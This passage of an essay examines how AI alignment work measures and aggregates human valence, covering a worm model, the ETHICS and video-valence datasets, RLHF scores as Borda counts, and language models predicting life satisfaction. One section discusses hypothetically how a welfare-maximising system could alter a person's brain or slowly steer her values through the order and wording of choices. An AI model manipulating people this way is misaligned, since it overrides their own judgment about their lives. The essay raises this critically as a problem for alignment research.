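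Worley replies that a friend's small misunderstandings do little harm because the friend has little power, but that a very powerful system would magnify them. Shah answers that Worley asserts this more than he argues for it. If Worley is right, though, his worry also applies to his own proposal, because a powerful system would magnify any error in measuring valence. In the brain-scan research described earlier, predictions of whether a picture felt good or bad, based on other people's responses, were right only slightly more often than chance.

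### Valence in a worm

Sennesh and Ramstead begin with an animal whose behaviour is much simpler. They suggest that valence first evolved to guide taxis, which is movement towards or away from something, such as a smell, and that brains later used the same method to steer the state of the body.

Their model organism is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. It can link signals from different senses, but not signals from different times, so its movements depend on what it senses now. A mouse or a person also acts on predictions, which makes it hard to separate what they find good from what they expect. For the worm, the signal is approximately

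r(t) = d/dt log γ(z(t))

where z is the worm's position and γ is the concentration of whatever attracts it there. The signal measures relative change, so going from 1 unit to 2 has the same effect as going from 100 to 200 in the same time. It is strongest when the worm heads straight towards the source, zero when it moves sideways, and negative when it moves away.

This has an odd consequence for adding up feelings. If the worm's needs stay the same, its total signal over a journey is

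log γ(end) − log γ(start)

so the route and the time spent anywhere along it make no difference. A worm that rests for an hour at the richest spot gets the same total as one that arrives at the last moment. If human valence worked this way, the area under Edgeworth's curve would show only how far someone had climbed, and forty years of steady contentment would add nothing.

That is a reason to doubt the worm's equation describes human happiness, and Sennesh and Ramstead don't claim it does. They say a model of humans would need to include learning over time, concepts, and people's understanding of each other. But culture affects feelings mainly through these same things, so the worm's equation is little help in deciding what to do when people from different cultures disagree.

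One of the proposals' own examples shows that feelings depend on beliefs, as the racing heart before a speech does. Someone may take a fast heartbeat for romantic attraction or for the effect of exercise, so a system that measured how good the moment felt would be measuring that belief as well as the person's values.

### From one person's values to everyone's

Mei would rather have a calm life than an exciting one, even though a park and a festival feel equally good to her. Her case is a useful test because the proposals would treat her ideal differently.

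| What the system learns from | What happens to Mei's wish for calm |
|---|---|
| Feelings attached to concepts | It counts if the idea of a calm life appeals to her |
| Shared mammalian emotions | The system starts without it and may learn it later |
| Innate rewards | It counts for nothing if both afternoons are equally rewarding |
| Combined valence signals | It counts if the prospect of calm produces a signal of its own |
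| Values inferred from other values | It counts if she wants calm for itself or as a means to something else |

Choosing what to measure therefore settles much of the argument about whether the ideals of Mei's culture matter. A designer might pick innate rewards because they seem more scientific than opinions, and thereby decide that Mei is wrong about her own life.

Even with a perfect account of Mei, we would not know how much weight to give her relative to Chi. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates two standard ideas: that a system serving one person should match that person's preferences, and that a system serving several people should aggregate theirs. Most of these proposals deal only with the one-person case. Butlin mentions that a system serving the public could promote an aggregate of many people's values, but his criteria are for judging whether each person's values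 are a good target. Sotala says that combining people's values is not his subject.

Anyone combining them would still have to choose each person's conversion numbers a and b and weight w. Even if people's innate reward functions turned out to be similar, a shared list of things that feel good wouldn't provide a shared unit.

Because people can resolve their inner conflicts in more than one way, Sotala suggests that AI systems might reduce disagreement by finding values that as many people as possible could accept and guiding everyone towards them. Changing a society's customs could change its members' values a great deal, so he thinks one might be very optimistic about reaching agreement. But the systems would then be creating some of the agreement they were supposed to discover.

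### Raising the score by changing people

An AI system that tries to make Ana's feelings as good as possible could build a park that she would rate 7, or alter her brain so that she would rate anything 10. If it compares only how she would feel afterwards, it will alter her brain. Drugs or years of gentle persuasion could also raise her ratings without improving anything else in her life.

A commenter on *Values, Valence, and Alignment* gives a similar example. Most of us don't want a drug that would maximise some brain signal, but people raised on such a drug would probably want it. The commenter thinks our refusal is a valid preference even though it doesn't maximise valence, and that we'd have to look at behaviour to discover such preferences.

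Sotala proposes judging what the system does to a person by her present values. If Ana is appalled by the thought of having her brain altered, the system may not alter it, however happy she would be afterwards, and it gets no credit for changes she would reject. If the system instead maximised how she would value outcomes after it had acted, it would be rewarded for changing her.

This is a good defence against sudden changes but a weaker one against slow changes. Suppose Ana's love of quiet is at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she never minds a change of one point but would refuse a larger one. The system could bring her down to 0 in nine steps. She would approve each step at the time, although at the start she would have refused to end up at 0.

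We could prevent this by always using her original values. But then the system would hold her to them even if she changed her mind for good reasons, and Sotala wants to avoid locking in people's values. To block only the wrong changes, the system would need to distinguish legitimate influences on her from illegitimate ones. V_now may include some views about that, but those views can change too.

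The system may also influence the judgment that is supposed to restrain it. Sotala would let it encourage people to consider situations they might otherwise have missed. He also says it might nudge them towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, if their present values allowed this. Since the order of the dilemmas can affect the conclusion, a system that chose the order could steer Ana without telling her anything false. The wording could matter too, because she might like a change described as becoming more relaxed but hate the same change described as ceasing to care about her work.

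Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. This would cover a system that tricked Ana into a harmful bargain. But to apply the definition, we'd have to know her reward function, which we can't infer from her behaviour without further assumptions. And if the system changed her reward function, she might serve the new one well, so we would have to decide whether to keep judging by the old one.

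Newborns and people who don't exist yet have no present values by which to judge a change, so Sotala's rule wouldn't stop a system from raising children to be easy to please. Their parents might object, but then what the children come to want would depend on their parents' values.

Different people's present values can also conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben would welcome a campaign that made loud festivals unfashionable, while Chi would hate it. The system wouldn't act directly on Chi's brain, but she might lose interest in festivals once her friends did. If her objection were enough to stop the campaign, anyone could block almost any change in a society's customs. If it weren't, the system would again need weights, this time to compare her objection with Ana's and Ben's approval.

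Sotala's answer is also difficult to reconcile with hedonism. If altering Ana's brain would make the rest of her life feel better and harm nobody else, a hedonist has to say that the change would be good for her and that she is mistaken to refuse it. A designer who respects her refusal anyway gives her judgment priority over her future feelings. He may be right to, but his system's objective is then no longer based entirely on how people feel.

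## Models trained to predict what people find pleasant

Researchers can train a model to predict how people feel without first settling what valence is. They collect judgments about what is pleasant and fit the model to them. But they still have to decide whom to ask, what to ask, and what to do when people disagree. These decisions set the conversions and weights of a welfare function, often without anyone noticing.

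### Pleasantness for a typical American

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgments. One of its five parts covers utilitarianism and has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk wrote short scenarios, such as eating an apple that turns out to be sour and eating a laundry detergent capsule, and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person involved. Because tastes differ, the researchers told workers to take the perspective of "a typical person from the US". Seven other workers checked each ranking, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with its entire ranking.

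This instruction names a group, but much of the research on aligning AI with human values doesn't. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 91 percent didn't specify whose values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values. The 82 percent figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because they sampled from papers that cite four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human preferences or feedback.

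A model trained on ETHICS reads one scenario at a time and gives it a score U. If people ranked scenario s₁ above s₂, training tries to make this loss small:

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the predicted probability that people prefer s₁. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred scenario is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred scenarios and lowers the others until the scores reproduce most of the rankings.

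Hendrycks and colleagues used rankings partly because utilities have no natural zero or unit, a point they credit to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. But von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between gambles to build a scale with equal steps. The workers in this study ranked outcomes that were certain, which gives only an order. The gaps between the model's scores depend on how consistently people ranked similar scenarios, so a gap of 4 needn't mean twice as much extra pleasure as a gap of 2.

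The best model tested put 81.9 percent of pairs in the right order, and 67.4 percent on a harder test of examples that simpler models tended to get wrong. Guessing would give 50 percent. These models are now of historical interest, but some of their mistakes are instructive. One rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant (15.2) than winning $101,101 (11.5). It also rated a half-full cup higher (0.2) than a half-empty one (−1.7).

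Other odd scores may not be mistakes. The same model gave saving 1,000 lives 8.8 and saving a million lives 9.3. The workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, and someone who saves a million people may not feel much better than someone who saves a thousand. The small gap would look absurd as a measure of how good the outcomes are. A utilitarian would add the feelings of the people saved, which the model isn't trained to do. It predicts only one person's r, so its users have to supply the rest of the welfare function.

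A pleasantness score may also reflect other judgments. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to extract moral value and hedonic value separately from the numbers GPT-3.5 uses to represent sentences. They found the two deeply entangled, so "winning the lottery" came out as morally good and losing a wallet as morally bad. If moral judgments also affect hedonic scores, a model might give a torturer's pleasure a low score because people disapprove of it. The model would then contain the kind of filter Harsanyi wanted, without anyone having argued for including it.

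ETHICS relied on English-speaking workers from the United States, Canada and Britain. To check for cultural differences, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel short examples from the commonsense morality section, and the majority's answers matched the original labels 93.9 percent of the time. They suspect that unfamiliar idioms explain many of the mismatches. This agreement is weak evidence that people in different cultures find the same things pleasant, because the examples concerned right and wrong. The researchers had also avoided divisive topics and dropped examples the original workers disagreed on, which made high agreement elsewhere more likely.

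### Two ways to label a video

Two datasets from 2022 treat disagreement in opposite ways. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected short videos from Reddit and Instagram and removed the sound. To build Video to Valence (V2V), a dataset of 26,670 videos, they showed Mechanical Turk workers two videos at a time and asked which one other workers would find more pleasant. They kept a pair only if at least eight of nine workers agreed.

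Workers reported their own feelings in response to the 61,046 videos in Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE). They chose from Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotions and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. The researchers collected about 13 responses per video and kept the full spread of answers, reasoning that a scary film doesn't scare everyone. For one video, 79 percent of viewers reported amusement, 21 percent surprise and 14 percent awkwardness.

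VCE still reflects the researchers' choices. They thought most internet videos are somewhat amusing, so they required anyone who chose amusement to choose another emotion too, even if they were only amused. The percentages also don't show which feelings occurred together. If half the viewers report joy and half report sadness, each half may have felt only one of these, or the same half may have felt both while the others felt something else.

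The best model's top guess for a VCE video was among the three strongest emotions 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.7 percent for always guessing amusement. On V2V, the best model put 86.7 percent of pairs in the right order but got the full order right for only 44.6 percent of lists of three or four videos. Since V2V contains only pairs on which almost everyone agreed, the V2V results don't show how well the model predicts preferences that people disagree about.

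Mazeika and colleagues also used the VCE responses to predict the V2V rankings. A formula with one weight for each of the 27 emotions was right 89.6 percent of the time, while a formula that used only joy did no better than chance. So when people agree about which video is more pleasant, the emotions they name carry most of the information about valence. But the formula uses the same weights for everybody, so it would count calm as equally pleasant for Mei and for Chi.

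Most of the workers were American, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't accurately represent how people in a broad range of cultures, or particular individuals, would respond. They discourage using the data in deployed systems and worry that predictions of emotion could make persuasive or addictive media more effective.

### What happens to the park and the festival

Suppose these researchers had asked about the town's choice. A third of the workers share Chi's tastes, the rest prefer the park, and everyone answers for themselves.

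| Rule for disagreement | What happens |
|---|---|
| A majority of seven must agree with the first ranking (ETHICS) | If the first worker put the park first, the pair survives about 83 percent of the time |
| Eight or nine of nine must agree (V2V) | The researchers drop the pair about 86 percent of the time |
| Keep every response (VCE) | Both reactions stay in the data |

If the pair is kept and labeled in the park's favor, the model learns to rank the park above the festival, even though the festival has the higher total. The label does not record that Chi's preference was the strongest.

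If the pair is dropped, the model can still score a park and a festival using what it learned from other examples, and a user who sees the scores won't know that people were divided. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could reveal such disagreement. They gave models a mixture of clear and contentious moral cases and measured how well the uncertainty of each prediction separated the two. The best model scored 69 percent on a measure where 50 percent is chance.

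Neither ETHICS nor V2V actually asked workers what they themselves would enjoy. If asked what a typical American or another worker would find more pleasant, Chi may well answer "the park". All nine workers would then agree, and the pair would pass even the strictest filter. The data would not record her own preference, even as a minority vote.

A model trained on the pairs that pass the filters has no record of the pairs they removed. A designer might defend the filters by comparing them with reflective equilibrium, which also starts from judgments that people make with confidence, but someone using that method can later reconsider a discarded judgment.

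### Comparisons as votes

Companies that make chatbots use much the same training rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that score highly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a score represents when the comparisons depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the model isn't given, such as who made each comparison.

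Their main theorem is that the learned scores rank options by their Borda count, which is a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here N is the number of options, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b, with p(a, a) = ½. An option's Borda count is therefore its average win rate. Roughly, training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted win rate equals its actual one, and an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any option any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

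With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. The park wins two thirds of the comparisons, so its score is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) above the festival's. If Chi enjoyed the festival a hundred times as much, the scores wouldn't change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine the same problem in a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If reading about them lowers the scores of 80 percent of users by 1 point and raises the scores of the other 20 percent by 10, mentioning them would add 1.2 points per user on average. But when comparing two answers, four out of five users would choose the one that leaves the grants out.

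With more options, the result can also depend on which ones people compare. Suppose the town adds a cinema, which Ana, Ben and Chi rate 3, 3 and 5, and a skating rink, which they rate 2, 2 and 6. Nobody's favourite changes, but all three people rate the festival above both new options, while Chi rates the park below them. The festival's average win rate is now 0.71 and the park's is 0.63, so the festival comes first.

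This matches the total only by luck. Suppose Chi rates the festival 4, the rink 3.6, the cinema 3.3 and the park 3 instead. Her order is the same, so the festival still comes first. But the park now has the higher total, 16 to 14, and two of the three residents prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, where the majority agrees with the average on every pair and the trained score still gets the order wrong.

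Annotators can exploit the rule. If Ana claims to like the festival less than the cinema and the rink, the festival's win rate falls to 0.54 and the park ranks first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is the average, over people, of how high it stands among each person's own options. The Borda count resembles the zero-one rule in giving everyone's scale the same length, but it uses only the order of the options and ignores the distances between them. Training a model on comparisons therefore puts different people's feelings on a common scale, even if its designers didn't intend to choose one. It also weights people by the number of pairs they label, so someone who labels ten times as many has ten times the influence.

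The learned order can still match the order of average utilities. It always does if people's departures from the average are random and equally spread for every option, as they might be if people only made careless mistakes. It may not match when a few people care far more than others about one option. No other method of training on comparisons solves this in general, because the comparisons are the same whether Chi loves the festival or slightly prefers it.

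One advantage of ignoring intensity is that it stops a utility monster from dominating. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A designer might reasonably use the Borda count for this reason, but should choose it deliberately.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Language models can now estimate people's wellbeing without any special training. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four of them on answers to the World Values Survey from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. They gave each model a description of a person that included age, income, health and country, and asked how satisfied that person was with life, from 0 to 10. (Life satisfaction is not a measure of momentary feeling.)

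The models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to four fifths of the survey answers and tested it on the rest, while the models had no training for the task. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also now old, and newer ones may do better.

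Where the errors fell matters more for a welfare function than their average size. After the researchers allowed for people's circumstances, reported satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though the descriptions named the country. The predictions were too low for Latin America, where people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported high satisfaction, and too high for sub-Saharan Africa, particularly Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya.

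Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think this is because the models learned mostly from text produced in rich, well-connected countries. That is plausible, but they measured internet use rather than the training text. Every method, including the regression, also did worst on people with low satisfaction, which may explain part of the pattern. Three of the models made their largest errors in Ethiopia, while Gemma made its largest in Mexico.

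The models also behaved as if people everywhere shared the same parameters θ. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same rise in both. A government that used the models to decide where extra income would do the most good would underestimate its value to people in poor countries and overestimate it in rich ones.

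Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct one of these errors by adding a sentence to tell Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with life than people in most other parts of the world. Claude's errors for sub-Saharan Africa fell substantially but didn't disappear. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other places they hadn't named.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that listening to unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. Three of the four models shifted their predictions for similar activities that the papers hadn't mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. They conclude that the models rely on similar wording rather than understanding. But a person who believed the papers might also expect similar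 activities to have similar effects, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

All these errors are errors in predicting answers. If people in one country choose high numbers more readily, a model that predicts a 7 where they report an 8 could still be right about how good their lives are. Training it on more answers from that country would fix the prediction, but would also train it to reproduce the local way of using the scale.

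### Alternatives to a single score

The smallest change would be to give each option a spread of scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model learns an average μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this in a simulation in which some options had the same value for everyone, while others were worth a lot to half the people and nothing to the rest. The model correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread. This could warn a town that its residents disagree. It would not show how strongly Chi feels, though. If the park and the festival are the only options, the formula gives the park the higher average whenever most people prefer it.

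A spread of ratings keeps more information than a spread learned from comparisons, but someone has to decide how to use it. In the town, the average and the lowest rating favour the festival, while the median favours the park. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging options by the low end of their spread, which is close to maximin. This rule guards against harm, but it gives almost no credit to an option that most people would love.

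Designers could instead train a separate model for each group or person. Income could then matter more in Ethiopia than in the Netherlands, and Mei's ratings of calm could differ from Chi's. But designers would have to choose the groups, and anyone who differs from the rest of their group would still be outvoted within it. Training a model for one person takes a lot of data. Mazeika and colleagues found that accuracy on VCE dropped substantially with fewer than 5,000 training videos, and watching that many would take one person about 20 hours. Starting from a shared model and adjusting it for each person should need much less data. Even perfect personal models would supply only each person's r, and the town would still have to set a, b and w.

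A third approach is to score several things separately and let people weight them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one reward function for each value and then a set of weights for each person. In the paper's example, driving through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while taking the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway even though it is slower. If she gives efficiency four times the weight, the totals are −9.2 for the centre and −9.6 for the highway, so she drives through the centre.

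For the town, the values might be calm and excitement. Mei could then give calm a high weight without anyone deciding that she is wrong about her own life. But someone has to list the values beforehand, and a value missing from the list can't affect the result. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and give fairness as an example. Calm may be another, if what one culture calls calm is what another calls boredom.

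The weights also bring back the problem of units. Weights of 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of ⅔ and ⅓, so a designer can scale each person's weights to add up to 1 without changing what the model predicts that person will do. But if the town then adds up different people's scores, it gives everyone the same total weight, however much or little they care.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a bigger change in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They question, in Smart and colleagues' summary, whether preferences adequately represent people's values, whether being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and whether matching preference data makes AI safe. They would instead hold an AI system to standards that fit its social role, such as assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

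People already judge each other this way. A good town clerk tells the council that most residents prefer the park, that Chi would be far happier at the festival, and that one resident in hospital hasn't answered. She then leaves the decision to the council instead of picking the option she predicts will please residents most. An AI system could meet that standard without putting everyone's feelings on one scale. But the council would still have to weigh Chi's five points against her neighbours' three, and somebody would have to decide who helps negotiate what a good clerk does.
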